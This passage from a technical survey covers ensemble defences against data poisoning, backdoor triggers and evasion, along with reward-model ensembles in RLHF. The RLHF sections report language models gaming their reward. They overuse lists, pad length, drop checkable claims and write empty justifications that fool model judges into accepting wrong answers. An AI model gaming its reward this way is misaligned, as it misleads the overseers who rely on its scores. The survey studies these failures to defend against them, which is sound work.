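Ordinary bagging offers much weaker protection, because each member's sample leaves out only about a third of the training examples, so one poisoned email would reach about 630 of 1,000 members. Smaller samples expose fewer members. If each member trains on 100 of 60,000 examples and 100 of the 60,000 are poisoned, only about 15 percent of the members receive any poison. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a certificate for bagging with random subsamples. On the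 MNIST digits, their ensemble was correct and certified on 91.1 percent of test images against an adversary who modifies, deletes or inserts 100 training examples.

A later method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), trains several members on each example, in a fixed pattern, to obtain larger certificates. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change at once. Certificates for individual inputs can overstate the total damage because they are calculated as if the adversary could use the full budget against each input separately.

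### What the certificates cost

More members allow a larger lead, but each has less data to learn from. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. The last column gives the largest number of training examples an adversary can insert or remove with at least half of the test images still correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Members | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
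|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 1,200 members, each learns digits from about 50 images, and the vote still works well. On photographs, which are harder to learn, going from 50 to 250 members reduced both the accuracy and the number of changes tolerated, because the weaker members rarely agreed by a wide margin. The loss is much smaller when the adversary can change only labels, since every member can use all the images without their labels. On photographs, 1,000 such members reached 89.0 percent accuracy and tolerated 392 false labels.

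Nelson's spammer needed to supply about 1 percent of the training set. Even when all k members agree, their vote can withstand at most k/2 insertions, so an ensemble trained on N examples needs at least N/50 members to withstand insertions of 1 percent. Each member then has about 50 examples to learn from, however large N is. That may be enough to recognize digits but is probably too few for most spam filters.

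*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. Under the conjecture, if accurate prediction requires at least n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Partition aggregation would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its members learn from as few examples as any method can.

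Poisoned emails can accumulate over repeated retraining until they exceed the number the certificate covers. If the owner retrains every week on all past mail and a spammer gets 20 poisoned emails into each week's data, the total reaches 100 in the fifth week, one more than the example vote tolerates. Discarding old mail removes some of the poisoned emails but leaves the members with less training data.

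### Why the vote doesn't protect against evasion

The certificate depends on each training example training only one member. But all 1,000 members vote on an email that arrives after training, so removing one phrase that all 600 "spam" voters rely on can make the vote a unanimous "not spam".

In a backdoor attack, the adversary poisons the training data so that a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, changes the model's output, and later includes the trigger in a message. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), partition aggregation protects against this attack if the trigger would have failed without the poison. Suppose members trained on clean data would classify a message containing the trigger as spam by 600 votes to 400. Up to 99 poisoned insertions can't change that result. But if the trigger already makes most of these members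 misclassify the message, the spammer needs no poison, and the certificate applies to a wrong answer.

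## What happens when a model is trained to score well with an ensemble?

Developers often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a model trained on human preferences, and adjust the language model to raise its scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes the language model give more answers of that kind. The language model can therefore end up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, as spammers exploit a classifier's, but without intending to. This makes it a reactive target, and developers have tried to protect the scores by combining several reward models.

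### Optimising against a reward model

People create training data for a reward model by comparing two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one. The reward model learns to give the answers scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability that people prefer answer 2 is 1/(1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than the other therefore has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The comparisons come from a fixed collection of answers, so the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons only indicates how accurate it is on similar answers.

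In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses scores, but it changes the language model. At each of thousands of steps, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those of the starting model.

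During training, the reward model's scores usually keep rising, while true quality often rises at first and then falls. This is called overoptimisation, and behaviour that earns undeserved reward is called reward hacking. Because human ratings are expensive, researchers often study these effects using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters.

### Two studies from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of five reward models. Mean optimisation uses the average score, worst-case optimisation uses the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the average minus a multiple of the variance of the five scores. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with a multiple of 0.5.

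| Answer | True quality | Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Fools one member | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Fools all members | 0.3 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Under the mean, the answer that one member overrates scores higher than the good answer. The two conservative rules correct this, but all three rules give the highest score to the answer that every member overrates.

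Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the training comparisons. In some experiments, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. The five ensemble members shared the same pretraining (the first phase of training, on general text) and the same preference data. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning on that data.

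With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the researchers observed no overoptimisation under either conservative rule, but selecting by the mean did cause it when labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With noisy labels, disagreement between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20 percent when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score.

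Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with an article.

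On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. After optimisation they disagreed much more, especially if their pretraining differed. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles also did better when their members had different pretraining. When the largest reward models selected Reddit summaries, a larger evaluator rated the selected summary above the starting model's in 85.3 percent of cases for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with different pretraining.

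Averaging the ensemble members' scores did not help when all the members made the same error and rewarded the same change in the model's output. About 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the passages they copied from the posts also doubled in length. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

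Part of the difference between the studies comes from how they measured success. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any quirk of the gold model counted as true quality. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the first two tasks and also examined how the answers changed. They trained each model roughly to convergence for each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues ran PPO for a fixed number of steps. Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between ways of combining scores, as one would expect if the remaining errors are shared. Both studies found that ensembles were usually better than a single reward model.

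### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why ensembles miss shared errors. They write the score that judge j gives to an answer as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is an offset that is the same for all answers to a given prompt, and eⱼ is an error that depends on the answer. A "judge" can be a reward model or a language model asked to grade answers. The offset can't change which answer wins, but eⱼ can.

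Suppose that each error is the sum of a part c shared by all J judges and an independent part uⱼ. As in the earlier formula for averages, adding judges shrinks only the individual part, so the variance of the average error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. If the offsets are the same for every judge, then

expected disagreement = Var(u)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared difference between a judge's score and the panel's mean. Disagreement therefore measures only the individual part. The table compares panels of four judges whose errors each have a total variance of 1.

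| Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

In these examples, the panel that agrees most is the least reliable.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared part. For example, suppose a language model writes two equally likely answers, and every judge scores them 1 and 3. The judges may be exactly right, or the true qualities may be 3 and 1, with every judge underrating the first answer by 2 points and overrating the second by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, but the better answer is different. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs information from outside the panel or another assumption about the errors.

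### How much can a search exploit?

Best-of-n selection favours answers with high scores, and so also those with large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab calculate how large these errors can get when the system searches K candidates. Let zₖ be the panel's average error on candidate k. They assume that zₖ has mean zero and that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. More precisely, the mean of exp(tzₖ) is at most exp(t²v/2) for every real number t.

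1. For any positive t, exp(t × the expected largest error) is at most the expected value of exp(t × the largest error), by Jensen's inequality.
2. The exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of the exponentials for all K candidates, so its expected value is at most K exp(t²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (log K)/t + tv/2.
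4. The best choice, t = √(2 log K / v), turns this into √(2v log K).

Apart from the prompt's offset, the selected answer's score therefore exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. Its true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that on average, because its score can be too high and the best candidate's too low.

The next table gives the first of these limits for judges whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Here v is 1 for one judge and 0.625 for four, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of judges grows.

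| Candidates searched | One judge | Four judges | Infinitely many judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.63 | 2.08 | 1.86 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 2.94 | 2.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.26 | 4.16 | 3.72 |

The limit is the same for infinitely many judges with 1,024 candidates as for one judge with 32. Searching more candidates can therefore cancel the benefit of adding judges, though the limit grows slowly with the number of candidates.

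The theorem still depends on an assumption about the distribution of candidates. Each candidate may depend on earlier scores, but given everything that came before, the next candidate's error must still average zero and have the same limit on its tails. RLHF can break this condition. Once the language model learns that lists score well, it writes more of them, and the judges overrate its later answers on average. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover training in which this happens.

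### Tests of the bound

Afrin and Shihab first simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates. The average largest error reached at most 79 percent of its limit, and the selected answer's overstatement reached at most 56 percent. The loss in quality reached at most 12 percent of its limit, so that limit is very loose. Since the simulated errors satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, these results check the calculations but don't show that real judges behave this way.

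With real models, four reward models from three families reduced error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. For one of the two language models tested, using four reward models instead of one to select from 32 answers reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the loss in quality fell only from 1.80 to 1.62.

They also tested every combination of five judges on school mathematics problems, using a small language model that rarely solved them. With 32 candidates per problem, selecting by the mean score of all five judges gave a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the single judge that had done best on separate data. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7 percent. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules both reached 10.8 percent, but with 120 test problems the difference from the mean was too small to be meaningful.

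Measuring a panel's shared error requires an outside standard, and a single stronger judge is an imperfect one. If that judge makes independent errors with variance 0.5, they look like a mistake shared by the whole panel, and a true error variance of 0.625 appears to be 1.125. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by measuring the panel's errors against two outside standards and taking the covariance of the two sets of results. This works if the standards' errors are unrelated to each other and to the panel's, as they might be for an exact answer checker and a separate judge. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as standards, the models' scores had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

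Even a panel of strong models can have few effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its panel of nine was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item.

### What happens as the ensemble grows?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) studies the best possible result of training with a KL penalty. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Lowering λ therefore exponentially increases the effect of any error in r.

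Suppose 8 percent of a model's answers are lists, and lists are one point worse than other answers. If the reward models on average rate lists one point better, the ideal trained model produces lists 19 percent of the time with λ = 1, 39 percent with λ = 0.5 and 93 percent with λ = 0.2. With a correct reward, lists would fall below 8 percent in each case.

The paper's theorem on ensembles applies to n reward models drawn independently from the same training process. As n grows, the true quality of a language model trained on their average approaches that of one trained on the process's expected reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the expected reward is correct, this is the ideal result. But if the process tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, a larger ensemble only brings the language model closer to one trained with that bias. The guarantee can also be weak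 in practice, because the constant in front of 1/√n may grow exponentially as λ falls.

The theorem supports using ensembles against errors that differ randomly between training runs. It also explains the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Using different pretraining seeds makes the training process more varied, but every ensemble member still learns from the same human comparisons.

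Scoring every answer with five separate reward models takes a lot of compute, which pushes developers towards less varied ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, in which members share most of one network or the developer averages their weights into a single model. Members that share a network are likely to make the same errors.

### Training against a panel of judges

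Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested what happens when training continues for a long time. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems without telling it the right answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model itself, acting as judge, answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost the same as in training with the true answers.

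When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which led the judge to output "yes".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four judges: the model itself and three models from different families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model had found phrases that led most of the judges to accept wrong solutions.

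Showing a single judge some of the true answers was more effective. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw answers for 10 percent of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it saw 1 percent. This fits Afrin and Shihab's result that a shared error can't be detected from a panel's own scores. The logarithm may also help, because it heavily penalizes a confident "No". If the judge knows the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2, so even rare checks can outweigh small gains from persuasive phrases. This method requires some problems with known answers, which are easier to find in mathematics than in creative writing.

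### Disagreement as a warning signal

Disagreement between models can't reveal errors they share, but it can help find errors that only one model makes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how well the gap between two reward models' scores predicted low quality. The correlation between the gap and true quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers optimised to create a large gap. Large disagreements were therefore a useful warning, while small ones carried almost no information. This suggests that penalising every disagreement adds noise to training on ordinary answers.

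They used the warning to repair the reward model in three steps.

1. Train a separate language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep the answers with unusually large gaps, and pair each with an ordinary answer labelled as better.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and train the reward model again from scratch. Repeat the process once.

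The search found serious errors in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges rated the highly scored answer worse than an ordinary one in 79 to 100 percent of sampled pairs, depending on the reward model.

With repaired reward models, language models kept improving for two to three times as many training steps as with conventional ones. Training was also more stable than with an ensemble that used its members' mean score, or that mean minus their standard deviation. However, the procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF, and Bukharin and colleagues note that it can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly.

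### Updating the reward models during training

Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers updated those models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of updating, similar to repeated retraining in performative prediction. In each round, the current language model wrote new answers, a gold model compared them, and the researchers trained a new reward model before optimising the language model again.

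Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, mostly in the first three rounds, and some remained after the fourth. The most effective approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the language model from its original version. When the researchers instead continued from an overoptimised language model, later rounds often failed to repair it. With small reward models, averaging the old ones with the new one was no better than using the new one alone. With larger reward models, averaging and worst-case optimisation did almost as well as pooling the comparisons.

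Updating the reward model more often can help on problems with checkable answers. *Cooper* (2025) trained the language model and reward model together on mathematics. With a fixed reward model, test accuracy fell from 58 to below 52 percent around step 120, while training rewards jumped to nearly their maximum. Accuracy kept improving when the reward model was updated, and ended at 58.05 percent.

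*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that, in clinical counselling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on the hacks found so far did not prevent reward hacking. The retrained model was 78.6 percent accurate on ordinary test comparisons and the original 78.5 percent, so this test gave almost no indication of how either would perform during training. Keeping the reward model and adding penalties for specific hacks as they appeared allowed longer training and produced better answers, but this method can act only after a hack has become visible in the model's answers.

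## Can boosting be carried out against the adversary itself?

Penalising each new hack, like retraining a filter on last week's spam, deals with exploits one at a time. Boosting could originally only reweight stored emails, but several researchers have extended it to cover every edit an attacker could make within stated limits.

### A game that includes the edits

Let U(x) be the set of all versions of an input x that the attacker can produce, including x itself. For a spam email, U(x) might contain every version with at most two words changed. A classifier is robust on x if it gives the right label to every version in U(x), and its robust error is the share of inputs on which it is not robust.

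In the new game, the column player weights versions of emails instead of the emails themselves. The minimax argument for ordinary boosting still applies. If for every such weighting some rule has an edge γ, then some fixed weighted vote of the rules is robust on every training email.

In the ten-email example, adding the edited version of email 3 raised the value of the game to 1/2, and no weighting of the three rules could give a correct majority on every email. Suppose the weak learner now finds a fourth rule, h₄, which classifies the edited email correctly and errs on emails 5, 9 and 10. The new weighting gives h₂ two fifths of the vote and the other three rules one fifth each. Only h₁ and h₃ misclassify the edited email, and together they have two fifths of the vote. No other email has more than two fifths of the vote against it, so the value of the game falls to 2/5 and the weighted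 majority is correct on all eleven emails.

### What each member has to get right

If members with more than half of the total weight are robust on x, the ensemble's weighted vote is also robust on x, because those members are right on whichever version the attacker picks. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale, 2021) bases a theory of boosting on this fact. With two labels, the weak learner must be able to take any weighting of the training examples and return a member that is robust on slightly more than half of the weight. The ordinary boosting argument then applies, with a member counted as right on x only if it is right on all of U(x).

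This requirement is hard for image classifiers to meet. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) cites a best robust accuracy of about 66 percent on CIFAR-10 and 38 percent on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The weak learner's robust accuracy would also have to stay above one half after the booster moves weight to the hardest images. With many labels, Abernethy and his co-authors set a somewhat weaker condition, that the ensemble member must be robust on more of the weight than an attacker can push towards particular wrong labels.

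In their experiments, five small networks reached 47.4 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 46.0 percent for one larger network. The main benefit was much shorter training. To save memory, they trained each new network against altered images while keeping the earlier networks' outputs for the unaltered images, so their theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they ran.

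A majority vote of classifiers can also be robust even if no single classifier is. Suppose three spam filters each rely on a different phrase, and a spammer can remove only one phrase. The spammer can evade any one filter, but the other two will still flag the message.

| Version of the email | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | right | right |
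| First phrase removed | wrong | right | right | right |
| Second phrase removed | right | wrong | right | right |
| Third phrase removed | right | right | wrong | right |

Each filter fails on one version, so this ensemble does not meet Abernethy's condition. But for any weighting of the four versions, at least one filter is wrong on no more than a third of the weight. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) requires only this kind of edge, on weighted versions instead of whole sets. It proves that no boosting method can guarantee perfect robust accuracy on the training set under a weaker condition.

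Their algorithm gives exponentially more weight to versions that have fooled more of the earlier members. They bound how far the ensemble's smallest margin is from the best possible, but the bound grows with the number of pixels and shrinks only as 1/√T over T rounds. For neural networks they use a simpler procedure, which trains each new network on images altered to fool the ensemble so far, including the new network. The table gives their results after five rounds on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

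| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| Five networks, margin boosting | 86.2% | 54.4% |
| Five networks, Abernethy's method | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Five networks trained together | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One deeper network | 82.7% | 52.3% |

Margin boosting did best on both measures, but four extra networks added only 2.5 points of robust accuracy. A stronger attack might lower all of these figures. In theory, boosting a weak learner that keeps its edge leads to 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images. Either these networks lose their edge as the weights shift, or the robustness they gain in training doesn't carry over to new images, and test accuracy alone can't show which.

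### One feature, one vote

The three filters suggest a provable defence. Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, divide the features into separate groups and train one ensemble member on each. An attacker who changes l features, by any amount, then affects at most l members. As in partition aggregation, each affected member can move one vote from the right label to another, so a prediction is safe if the right label leads by more than 2l votes.

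Mesterharm and his co-authors trained an ensemble of 25 members to recognise italic characters and tested it on 5,248 examples. Its vote misclassified about 6 percent of them, and would misclassify at most 10 percent if an attacker could change five features of each. Their theorem adds a small allowance for chance to cover new characters from the same source. With a test set of this size, the worst-case error on new characters is at most 12 percent, with about 98 percent confidence.

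The method works only if the features are redundant enough that a small group of them gives a fairly accurate prediction. Using larger groups makes each member more accurate but leaves fewer members to outvote the affected ones. The guarantee holds whether or not the changes in the data are malicious, and Mesterharm and his co-authors consider it most useful when they are not, as with a faulty sensor in a car.

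*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) also trains members on subsets of features, chosen by importance and sensitivity to noise. The paper reports better resistance to evasion on synthetic data, measured by how many queries an attacker needs, but does not prove a limit on the error.

### Members that are rarely robust

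Some learners produce filters that are accurate on ordinary mail but robust on only a small share of it, perhaps 10 percent. A vote among such filters may have no robust majority, so Blum and his co-authors propose an algorithm that uses each filter only where it is reliable.

1. Train a filter on ordinary examples.
2. When a message arrives, consider every email that an attacker could have turned into it. If the filter gives all of them the same label, use that label. Otherwise the filter abstains.
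3. Train the next filter on examples for which an attacker can make every earlier filter abstain. Repeat this for a set number of rounds.
4. Classify a new message with the first filter that doesn't abstain.

Step 2 requires robustness over a larger set than U(x). If an attacker can change two words in each email, they can turn two emails that differ in four words into the same message, so the filter must give the same label to all emails within four words of x.

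Suppose each filter is robust in this sense on 10 percent of the examples it trains for, and the owner wants a robust error of at most 10 percent. The theorem requires 30 filters, each with an ordinary error of at most 0.5 percent. Each round covers at least a tenth of the remaining mail, so after 30 rounds at most 0.9³⁰, or 4.2 percent, remains. Ordinary mistakes add at most 0.005/0.1, or 5 percent.

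Blum and colleagues prove that the larger set is necessary. For some problems, no method can bring the robust error below one half, even when the learner makes no ordinary mistakes and is robust over U(x) on half of the data. If the learner is robust over U(x) on more than half of the data, ordinary boosting is enough.

They also show that a second layer of boosting relaxes the limit on ordinary error to a sixth of the robust accuracy. Image classifiers still seem to exceed this limit. On CIFAR-10, the single network in Abernethy's tests had a robust accuracy of 28.9 percent against perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the usual size, which would allow an ordinary error of about 4.8 percent. The attack-trained networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 14 to 19 percent of unaltered images. Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, because the owner has to check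 a set of possible originals for every message.

### From training emails to new ones

Robustness on a training list doesn't guarantee robustness on later mail. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that any class of rules with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the set U(x). The learner may have to return a combination of rules that is not in the class.

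A small version of their construction has six spam emails and 15 rules, one for each pair of emails. Each rule calls everything spam except one edited version of each email in its pair, and no two rules miss the same version. If the actual mail contains only four of the six emails, the rule for the other pair is robust on all of it. A learner that has seen two of the four can eliminate the rules that fail on those two, but six rules remain, and only one of them is robust on all four.

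With only six emails, more examples would solve the problem. Montasser and his co-authors combine ever larger versions of it into one class. The class has a VC dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn without an attacker, but with an attacker no amount of data is enough for a learner that must return a single rule. In the six-email problem, a majority vote of any three of the 15 rules is robust on all six emails, because at most one of the three misses any given version of an email.

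Their proof for the general case uses boosting.

1. Train candidate rules on small subsets of the training examples, so that each rule is robust on its own subset.
2. Treat two versions as the same if every candidate is right on both or wrong on both. This leaves a finite number of versions to weight.
3. Show that for any weighting of these versions, some candidate has an error below one third.
4. Boost until at least 5/9 of the votes are right on every version.
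5. A short list of training examples is enough to reconstruct the resulting vote. A theorem about such compressed predictors then limits its robust error on new examples from P.

The proof shows that robust learning is possible, but it doesn't provide a practical method. The amount of data required can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the first step requires a learner that can find a rule with no robust errors on the examples it receives. A vote may also rarely be needed in practice. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a condition under which a single rule from the class is enough, and suggests that most natural classes satisfy it.

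The theorem still depends on P. It allows the attacker to edit each email, but the emails before editing must come from the same distribution as the training data.

### The exact worst case for stumps

In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein train stumps against the most damaging change an attacker can make to the input. They let the attacker change every feature independently by up to ε, so the worst total score is the sum of the worst scores for each feature.

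Suppose a feature has the value 0.5, ε is 0.1, and three stumps read that feature. Positive scores favour the right label.

- Stump A gives 2 above 0.45 and −2 otherwise.
- Stump B gives −1 above 0.55 and 1 otherwise.
- Stump C gives 1 above 0.2 and −1 otherwise.

The attacker can choose any value from 0.4 to 0.6. The score changes only at a threshold, so checking three intervals is enough.

| New value of the feature | A | B | C | Total |
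|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.60 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The worst score for this feature is 0. If the stumps on all other features add up to at least 1 in their worst case, the total stays positive and no permitted edit can flip the decision. With T stumps, the calculation takes time proportional to T log T for each input.

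To train the ensemble, the algorithm replaces each example's score in AdaBoost's exponential loss with its worst-case score. To choose the next stump, it tries each feature with a list of thresholds and finds the two output values that minimise this loss. This minimisation is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

For trees with several questions, where the exact calculation is NP-hard, Andriushchenko and Hein add up each tree's worst score over the leaves the attacker can reach. In the example above, this shortcut would give −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 instead of 0, because A and B have their worst scores at different values of the feature. The total can be lower than the true worst case but never higher, so a positive total still proves robustness.

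The next table compares ordinary boosted trees with trees trained this way. The features run from 0 to 1. An exact solver computes the worst-case error for ordinary trees. The certified error is the share of test inputs that the trees misclassify or that the shortcut cannot prove robust.

| Data | ε | Ordinary trees, error | Ordinary trees, worst-case error | Robust trees, error | Robust trees, certified error |
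|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 81.0% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% | 27.3% | 35.7% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 3.4% | 37.6% | 6.9% | 21.4% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 89.6% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.6% | 8.1% |

Certification lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat on four of the five tasks, but the gains are large. The digits also help explain why earlier tree ensembles were so fragile. Most pixels are fully black or fully white, and ordinary trees often put their thresholds near those values, where a tiny change to a pixel can cross them. The robust trees put nearly all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which a change of 0.3 to a black or white pixel cannot cross.

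The method does much worse on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the certified error was 74.7 percent, and the trees misclassified 58.5 percent of images even without an attack. The best certified neural network in the 2019 comparison had a certified error of 68.0 percent.

### Trees for attackers with a budget

*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a list of rules and a budget, which suits someone who lies on a loan application better than a limit of ε on every feature. Each rule specifies which feature the attacker can change, in what range, by how much, and how much of the budget the change uses. On data about credit-card defaults, for example, an attacker could lower a bill between 20,000 and 500,000 Taiwan dollars by 4,000, using 10 units of the budget. Rules can also cover categories, such as marital status, and changes possible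 in only one direction.

Treant grows each tree to minimise its loss after the attacker's best response. An ordinary algorithm grows a tree one question at a time, and a question that looks good can give the attacker a new option at an earlier question. The paper illustrates this with seven training examples whose targets are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can push the third example to either side of the first question. The table gives the total squared error after the attacker's best response.

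| Tree | Loss under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree with one question, predicting −1 and 2 | 5.00 |
| One question, trained for the attack, predicting −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.70 |
| The same tree with a second question on the right | 3.75 |
| The same two questions, with a constraint | 3.00 |

The second question splits the right-hand group and lowers the prediction for the third example from 1.6 to 1, which is closer to its target of 0. The attacker would then do more damage by sending the example left, where the prediction is −1.5. Treant prevents this by requiring that the move already assumed, sending the example right, remain at least as harmful as sending it left. The new leaf therefore predicts 1.5 instead of 1, and the total loss falls.

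Calzavara and his co-authors combined Treant's trees in a random forest and tested it with an exhaustive search over the edits that mattered. They compared it with adversarial boosting and with an earlier method by Hongge Chen and colleagues, which checks only four possible attacks at each question. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the largest budget. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

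| Data | Adversarial boosting | Chen's method | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Treant's accuracy on the credit data was 80.9 percent, only slightly better than the 78 percent a model would get by always predicting the more common label. In Andriushchenko and Hein's tests, Chen's method did better than adversarial training on six of eight data sets, but here it did worse than adversarial boosting on all three. The implementations also differed, but the reversal suggests that a method's success against one kind of attacker doesn't reliably predict its success against another.

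### Votes over random noise

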